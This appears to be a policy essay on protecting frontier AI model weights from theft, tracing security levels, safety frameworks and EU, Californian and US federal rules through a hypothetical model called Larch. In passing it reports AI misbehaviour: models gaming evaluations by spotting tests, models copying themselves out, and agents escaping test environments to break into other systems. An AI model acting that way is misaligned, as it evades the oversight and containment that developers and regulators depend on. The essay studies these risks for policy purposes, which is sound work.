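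Every copy of a model's weights gives an attacker another target, so guards at the main data centre are of little use if a less secure copy sits elsewhere. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service and installation on a customer's own machines. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 would already forbid. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought that reducing access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

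The way people use a model also limits how well anyone can protect it. One defence at the higher levels is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Larch's weights take up two terabytes. Suppose the developer allows just enough outgoing traffic for 1,000 researchers, each receiving ten tokens a second at about four bytes per token. The cap would be 40 kilobytes a second, and a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 19 months to copy the weights. With a million people using the public service at once, the same allowance per person comes to 40 megabytes a second, and the copy would take about 14 hours.

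The numbers are invented, but they show why SL5 is much harder to combine with a popular product than with internal research. RAND asks for completely isolated storage "except for production use" and says that serving customers at SL5 needs more research and development. Its experts argued heatedly about rate limits in general. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

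In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study argues that a stolen model remains valuable even after its developer releases a better one. Nevo's main worry is that someone will use a stolen model "to do something terrible", and a more capable successor at the company doesn't prevent that. He seems right, since a stolen copy becomes less dangerous only as defenders adapt and other people's models catch up. The developer's next model matters more for commercial or strategic rivalry, although Nevo thinks that even then a theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

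### The evaluation comes after the building should have started

Larch's developer can estimate most of this in advance, because it controls the number of copies and can guess which governments would be interested. But it can't measure Larch's capabilities until the model exists, and by then the weights have already been worth stealing for some time.

Testing may also underestimate a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability before improving security could therefore wait too long, even if its testers are quick.

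RAND's 2024 study describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and says some of the necessary work might take years, but it gives no timetable in years for each level. It advises companies that have to climb several levels within a few years to begin the slow measures for the higher levels while still completing the lower ones.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. He proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Their draft covers only the requirements that companies have to plan years ahead.

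For buildings, the draft adapts the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, generally without windows, and builders must, as far as possible, include shielding against stray radio signals from the start. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Larch's developer could hardly add all this to a rented hall in a few weeks.

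The security requirements also limit where the developer can train Larch. Each protected enclave must be in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several sites. A developer would need to know about this limit before designing the training run, long before anyone evaluates the model.

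Under the draft standard, an AI chip should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it or attacks the chip itself. Current products fall short because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks and, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a secure area in the host computer's processor. New security features take years to develop, and buyers have to request them while the manufacturer is still working out the chip's architecture, so it is too late to do so for a model due next year.

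The draft divides staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. It describes this system as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, but leaves open whether that is enough. If it isn't, companies may need classified contracts or even new legislation, and they can't control the timing of either.

Suppose that Larch's tests end in June and show that it needs SL5. If the task force had already met its goal and Larch's developer had prepared everything, the protection could be in place by December. If the developer had prepared nothing, the weights would stay at their existing security level for years, or the developer would have to take them out of use and perhaps delete them. RAND mentions that protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them could reduce this gap. Nevo proposes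 small pilot facilities that can run a model but not train one, partly to serve as "emergency" sites for models found after training to need protection.

A company could understandably hesitate to build SL5 security before tests show a need for it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests will show that need, that SL5 would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, and that building early gains two years of this protection. Building early then prevents an expected 2.4% of the harm that a theft would cause (0.3 × 0.04 × 2), so it pays only if that harm is more than about 42 times the cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion, the harm would have to exceed roughly $800 billion.

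A severe pandemic could cost more than that, but the developer would bear only a small part of the loss. Nevo makes the same point without calculating the amounts, adding that a company spending heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. The calculation somewhat understates the facility's value, because the facility would also protect Larch's successors. Still, it explains why Nevo wants the government to own the sites and why he talks about "optionality", meaning that the tools should exist before anyone decides to use them.

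### How secure developers are now

Developers rarely publish their security level. In the FAR.AI talk, Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 draft, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few were beginning work on SL4. This is one well-placed person's guess, and she said that the information is not in any public source. If she is roughly right, most developers were not yet fully protected against their own employees, let alone against states.

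Nevo said in his interview that machine learning software and hardware are unusually insecure because the industry is in such a hurry. For example, hardly anyone audits the built-in code of the graphics chips that run models. He wrote in his essay that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

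Much of the technology for the higher levels is also unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing, which protects weights and other data in special hardware while a program uses them, came fourth in importance. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells audits and red-teaming. They disclose this conflict, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for it. But RAND had already called confidential computing promising and not yet ready for production in 2024, so the conflict alone doesn't explain its place on the 2026 list.

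Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed theft in the public record up to December 2025, but this is only slightly reassuring because the record would look about the same if a capable state had taken something. Officials told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though those were leaks and not break-ins by a state.

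### Separate tracks for security and deployment

Developers set out how they will respond to dangerous capabilities in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how these documents should be structured. One set of indicators measures risk, for instance through a capability test. When the result passes a threshold, the company's controls have to meet a matching threshold. If the company can't meet it, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

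The controls fall into two main groups, which Stelling and colleagues call containment measures (weight security, including measures to stop the model from copying itself out) and deployment measures. One test result can trigger both, but not necessarily at the same time. If Larch passed a biological threshold in the middle of post-training, containment would be urgent immediately because the weights would already exist. Filters on public use could wait until release. Controls on use by the developer's own staff would be less urgent than containment but more urgent than public filters, and a framework that mentions only "deployment" may leave them out.

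Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which Nevo examined, linked a capability directly to a RAND level. For a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, the company planned to reach SL2. Nevo objected that SL2 would stop opportunists but not criminal syndicates or insiders. The objection is strong, because those are the people to worry about with a weapon of that kind. Still, the framework stated a level that an outsider could criticise.

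According to Nevo, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not commit to any concrete security measure, benchmark or process, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. That criticism is at least partly out of date, because OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lists particular security measures, separately from its safety mitigations. One of these security measures, running models in a sandbox, would matter as much before launch as after it.

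Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest, at only 34%, Cohere's framework scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score applies to the older version and doesn't show whether the new one is stronger or weaker.

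To produce these scores, the assessors, all from SaferAI, applied 65 weighted criteria to each company's document. The part on risk analysis covers thresholds for controls, and its median score was 17%, while the best a company could achieve by copying competitors was 39%. The part on risk treatment covers the containment and deployment measures themselves, and the corresponding figures were 21% and 54%. Both parts also include other criteria, so neither median measures security alone. Still, companies scored lower on the analysis that should justify their precautions than on the precautions, which matters because a company can promise encryption and monitoring without having worked out how much of either would be enough.

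The percentages need some care because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, and a company might do more or less than that. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and other colleagues, and Campos is also one of the assessors. It borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance, which had decades to develop their methods. A framework with a low score is missing things those industries would expect, but the model it covers isn't necessarily unsafe.

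### Who decides that the level has been reached

Most of the twelve companies left the decision to themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as large as pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could do the same without breaking their commitments.

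Revisions had also reduced the strength or precision of some commitments. Because the companies didn't always explain the changes, an outsider couldn't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. This matters more for security than for most subjects, since a developer that falls short of a required level can lower the requirement much faster than it can improve the data centre.

The SL5 draft doesn't solve this problem. The company chooses the capability thresholds above which a model needs SL5, and its own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. In government practice, an official from outside the project would normally certify it. Thiergart and colleagues did at least consult widely, and they thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, though this doesn't imply that those people endorse the draft. But expert advice on the contents of a standard is not an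 independent check that a particular facility meets it.

Another RAND study compared how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to comply with security standards. It found that a working regime needs four things: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. For AI, the options range from government standards, or an authorisation that companies would need before selling to federal agencies, to industry certification and self-regulation with government help. The SL5 draft supplies much of what is needed for security requirements at the top level. Larch's developer could follow it closely without anyone outside the company confirming that the doors, chips and staff were as described.

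## Laws that place both duties on the developer

Frontier developers in the European Union and California already have legal duties that cover both safety evaluation and weight security. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. These laws all place both duties on the developer. This avoids some of the problems of divided reviews because one company holds all the evidence, but it also lets that company decide much of what counts as secure enough.

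*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares state and international rules, found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access. The rules differ in how much they specify, who reviews the result, and how they treat copies held outside the developer's buildings.

### Four duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Larch, at 10^26, is well over the line. Under Article 55 of the Act, the company that provides such a model has four duties:

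1. It must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
2. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Deployment controls mostly fall under this duty.
3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
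4. It must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 doesn't define an "adequate" level of cybersecurity or explicitly tie that level to the evaluation results. A provider can fill in the details by following an approved code of practice. The article also lets it instead follow a European standard, which creates a presumption that it complies, or show the Commission that it has complied adequately in some other way.

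The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

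### How the Code connects safety and security

A company that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage risk across its models. For each model it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safety or security measures and repeats the assessment.

Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring its answers and restricting early access to vetted users. These have to withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning well enough for the way the company plans to release the model. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Both bear on the same decision about whether the risk is acceptable, so a company can't properly complete the safety work and postpone security.

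Commitment 6 requires a Security Goal, in which the company names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code describes the latter as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no initial access to the target. This description almost exactly matches the outside attacker in RAND's SL3. *Safety Security Framework*, a template for documents of this kind, calls for "at least RAND SL3".

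The goal must also include "other expected threat actors", taking into account the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. It therefore covers a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects one to attack, so two developers with equally dangerous models could set different but defensible goals. The reference to expected capabilities is still useful, because a developer that waits for Larch's final test results before planning its security has arguably misread the commitment.

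Like OpenAI's framework, the Code addresses model escape in two places. It lists loss of control among the risks every signatory must assess, and it classes models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems as insider threats.

An appendix lists specific measures for "unreleased model parameters", parameters being another name for weights. They include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
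- alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and in transit
- limits on how fast data can leave through software with access to the weights
- background checks on people who can read or change them

A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. It can also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable, which is sensible for small early models but allows the company to delay expensive measures.

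A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. For other models, the duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The Code is stricter about outside checks on safety than on security. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company searched early and found no one qualified. The Code calls for independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company itself judges whether it is. Outside testers could therefore find that Larch gives real help with a biological weapon without anyone outside the company checking whether Larch is protected well enough for that risk.

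### A single report to the AI Office

The Model Report again covers both safety and security. It contains the evaluation results, the safety mitigations and their limits, the Security Goal, and an explanation of how the security measures meet that goal. The company must also describe how far those measures align with outside guidance, and the chapter gives RAND's weight-security study as an example. The AI Office can then at least compare the model's capabilities with the attackers the company is preparing for.

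The company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to a list of environment assumptions, and Larch's report should include the theft of its weights. The company must update the report if one of the conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, or if people start using it in a materially different way. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

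None of this amounts to a licensing system. The company delivers the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If a company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, the AI Office may let it deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. Signatories promise not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, but they judge this themselves, using criteria from their own frameworks.

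The deadlines for reporting incidents are more exact. The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, after learning that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement starts a year later for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 than for new models, as Hill reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

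The first requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

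The AI Office then turned to the incidents of the summer, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). More detailed questions to the two companies followed in the autumn, covering how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

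OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the reports did not give the Commission an overall view and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her remarks support the argument, made in an open letter that Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to verify them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code made a similar point in 2025, when they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

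By early December 2026, the AI Office had publicly done no more than request information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Any such case will have to deal with the Act's research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives some support to that reading because it mentions risks from development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers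 models that escape during testing.

The exemption could matter just as much for the theft of early checkpoints. Signatories of the Code have promised to protect these checkpoints throughout development, but a company that hasn't signed could argue that its legal duty begins only when the model goes on the market. That argument would be weaker if the company already used Larch in a system it had put into service, even an internal one. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such a model can count as being on the market, and the exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

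### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Larch reaches that threshold in pre-training and exceeds it as soon as post-training begins. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, and Larch's developer is presumably one.

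SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down and made cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter, more flexible framework whose details companies fill in as best practice develops.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, chooses mitigations, uses outside assessors and handles risks from its own internal use of models. It must also describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Safety and security therefore go into one document, as in the EU, but the law doesn't specify what kind of attacker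 the security must withstand or set minimum measures.

The state can penalise a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. Penalising a company whose framework covers every required topic but makes only modest promises would be harder. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will", as many companies had already done in their voluntary frameworks.

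A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the developer may redact its transparency documents to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security. This is reasonable, since a detailed description of how a developer protects its model weights would help someone steal them. But it also makes weight security harder for the public to scrutinise than safety results.

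SB 53's duty to report theft is also narrower than the EU Code's. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists unauthorised access to weights, and modifying or copying them out without authorisation, under "critical safety incident". In the enacted law, these count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This provision would not require the developer to report the theft of Larch if no one had yet been hurt as a result.

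Whether anyone really checks compliance is disputed. ARI, an advocacy group, opposes making SB 53 the federal standard, arguing in part that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view the law more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that it trusts companies to design their practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But they also write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. ARI's argument seems stronger on weight security, because a whistleblower may report that Larch's encryption keys are on a shared drive, but nobody outside the company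 has a routine reason to check.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections for models within their control. Later amendments brought the law closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

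Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Nee, a corporate lawyer, writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the act requires large frontier developers to adopt "cybersecurity safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access" for model weights. If her summary is precise, this duty is somewhat stronger than California's duty to describe and follow one's own practices, though it would still leave open how strong the safeguards must be. Nee concludes that AI and cybersecurity can no longer be separate specialisms.

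### Who checks the security

As introduced in 2025, two California bills dealt with those who might certify or audit AI developers. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct and independence, but it would not have required frontier developers to hire one. The bills could have improved the quality of security audits, but developers would still have chosen whether to have one.

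The EU and California rules, which were already in force in 2026, compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security standard? | The developer sets its goal, which must cover insiders and well-resourced criminals | The developer, in its published framework |
| Who checks it? | The AI Office, through reports, requests and evaluations | The attorney general, who can sue over violations |
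| Must outsiders audit security? | Only if in-house expertise is inadequate | No |
| Does release need approval? | No, but the AI Office must receive a report | No, but the developer must publish a report |
| What must cloud hosts do? | Nothing under Article 55 | Nothing |
| What must customers who deploy the model do? | Nothing under Article 55, unless they change the model enough to become its provider | Nothing |

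The EU column assumes that the developer follows the Code. A company that complies in some other way must persuade the Commission that its approach is adequate, and the Commission may well use the Code's minimum attacker as a benchmark.

### A stolen copy on someone else's servers

The laws are hardest to apply when someone steals a copy that was neither public nor held by the developer. Suppose a bank licenses Larch's weights so that it can keep customer data away from the developer. It runs the model on servers rented from a cloud host it chose. A criminal group uses a flaw in the host's software to copy the weights. Nobody has been hurt so far, and the bank tells Larch's developer three weeks later.

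EU law requires the developer to protect the model adequately, so a theft of the weights doesn't by itself prove that the developer broke this duty. The protection was probably inadequate if a criminal syndicate of the kind described in the Security Goal got in easily. But a developer might have met its goal and still lost the weights to a state agency that made a great effort to steal them.

It is less clear whether the duty extends to the host's machines. Article 55 covers the model and its "physical infrastructure" without specifying whose infrastructure. Commitment 6 refers to the signatories' models and "their physical infrastructure", where "their" could mean the models' or the companies'. The detailed measures apply to "unreleased" parameters, but the Code doesn't define "unreleased", so the developer could argue that it released this copy when it licensed it to the bank.

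The better reading is probably that weights stay unreleased until the public can download them. Commitment 6 applies until the weights are published or securely deleted, and licensing them privately does not meet either condition. The Code also includes "accountability over all copies" of stored parameters, and it is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of controlling systemic risk. On this reading, the developer should have listed the host's servers in its register and made sure they were secure enough to meet its goal. If it never asked where the bank would run Larch, it has probably fallen short of the Code. But the Code is voluntary, so falling short of it is not automatically a breach of the Act, and the developer could still try to show that it had complied in another way.

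The bank's delay doesn't put the developer in breach of the reporting deadline, because the five days start only when the developer learns of the theft. But the developer should have told customers how to report incidents to it. The deadline applies to serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code lists the theft of weights among the incidents to report, but under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own. A developer that wanted to stay quiet could therefore argue that a theft with no known victim isn't yet a serious incident. This would be a poor reason for silence, because a warning would be most useful in the early days.

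The developer may have breached the Code even before the theft. The Code requires a developer to update its Model Report when a change in how the model is used materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable. If Larch's report assumed that the weights would stay on the developer's servers, licensing a copy changed how the model was used, and handing over the weights without revising the report may have broken that commitment.

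Under California's SB 53, whether the developer broke the law depends heavily on its own framework. If the framework promised security checks on every licensed copy and the developer skipped them, it broke the law by not following the framework. If the framework covered only the developer's own data centres, the state would have to argue that the framework left out something the law required. That argument depends on the meaning of "unreleased", which SB 53 doesn't define.

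The law does define "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for use or copying. "Released" can hardly be intended to mean the same thing, because the protection would then end as soon as Larch's developer opened its online service, even though nobody outside had the weights. But the protection could plausibly be read as covering only weights the developer has kept to itself, which would exclude the bank's copy. Since nobody has been hurt, the theft isn't in itself a reportable critical safety incident.

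New York's 72-hour reporting deadline applies only if the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident under the law. In Illinois, the developer would have to show that it had adopted safeguards, and a court might have to decide whether those safeguards had to cover a host the developer didn't choose.

On these facts, neither the bank nor the host has breached any of these AI laws. In the EU, the bank would become a provider with its own duties only if it modified Larch heavily. Commission guidance suggests a threshold of one third of the original training compute, which for Larch is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. The host has general cybersecurity duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, but these concern the security of its services. The host therefore has no duty based on how dangerous Larch is, even though it has the most direct control over the machines. The essay on dri.es recommends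 the opposite.

Larch's developer can close much of this gap by contract. It could require the bank to use a host that meets the Security Goal, allow inspections, and report a break-in within a day. On the better reading of the EU Code, the developer needs such an arrangement before it hands over the weights. Under SB 53, it clearly needs one only if it has promised one in its own framework.

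## Dividing review between government agencies

The EU and the US states with AI laws make developers responsible for both safety evaluation and weight security. The US federal government has no such law, and in 2026 several of its agencies split the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are unusually good at hacking. The Commerce Department runs a testing centre and controls exports, and in June it used its export powers to force two of Anthropic's models out of service. Bills in Congress would change these roles, mostly by giving one department the power to stop a dangerous model.

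### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

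The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. If Larch could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers, the NSA would have no reason under the order to designate it. This is a large omission. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

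The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners' access, which may be well before the public's, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes them as coming before publication. If Larch's developer gave partners access in September and opened the service to everyone in November, the government's access would fall in August. The order doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partner stage.

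Breaking Defense also reports that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. That is probably true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test much as a customer would. To test an unreleased model, the agency needs the developer's cooperation, which is voluntary under the order.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Officials therefore can't cite Section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they keep any powers other laws give them, which Section 5 of the order expressly preserves. The distinction between Section 3 and those other powers became important ten days later.

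The order is vague about protecting the models that companies hand over. It makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but never mentions weights or specifies who decides what is appropriate. "Access" could mean an account on the developer's own service or a copy of the weights on an agency's machines. If the NSA only had an account, a leak would reveal what its testers had learned about Larch, whereas a copy could be stolen and would expose the model itself. The NSA may well protect a copy better than most AI companies would, but the order also encourages wider use of covered models, where appropriate, by operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those organisations could safely use a hosted service, though none could plausibly protect a two-terabyte file of weights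 from a foreign intelligence agency.

### The testing centre beside the NSA

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House finished the framework by then but kept it confidential. CBS News found in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or reveal whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or who can see it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

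Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that when the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. It adds that a foreign developer might get into trouble at home for submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. Developers are entitled to ask about a model under development, which helps somewhat, but they can't get a reliable answer until there is a model to test, and they have to plan their buildings and staff long before that.

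Secrecy on this scale isn't obviously necessary. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and that some test details should stay classified. But she notes that encryption export rules have for decades publicly stated the key length that triggers a control, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes the same approach for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests. This seems right, because telling Larch's developer that a certain level of automated hacking triggers a review would help an attacker very little.

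The order doesn't name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was already testing models for Commerce. It gives a consulting role only to Commerce, acting through CAISI's parent institute. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought being closer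 to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

CAISSI still works with the security agencies. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguish an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the problem and acted without instruction. If an outsider tricked Larch into attacking someone by planting commands in a web page, the agencies would count its actions as instructed and treat the episode mainly as a conventional security matter.

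This guidance is some evidence that separate agencies can agree on matters where their subjects overlap. The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents to both CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so both should learn of any incident a company chooses to report. But agreeing on incident advice is much easier than jointly deciding whether a model is safe to release, and no public document shows which agency would prevail if the NSA and CAISSI disagreed about Larch.

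### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the government stopped two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version of it with extra guardrails for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that experts considered Mythos able to exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace, and that Anthropic had at first restricted it to selected partners.

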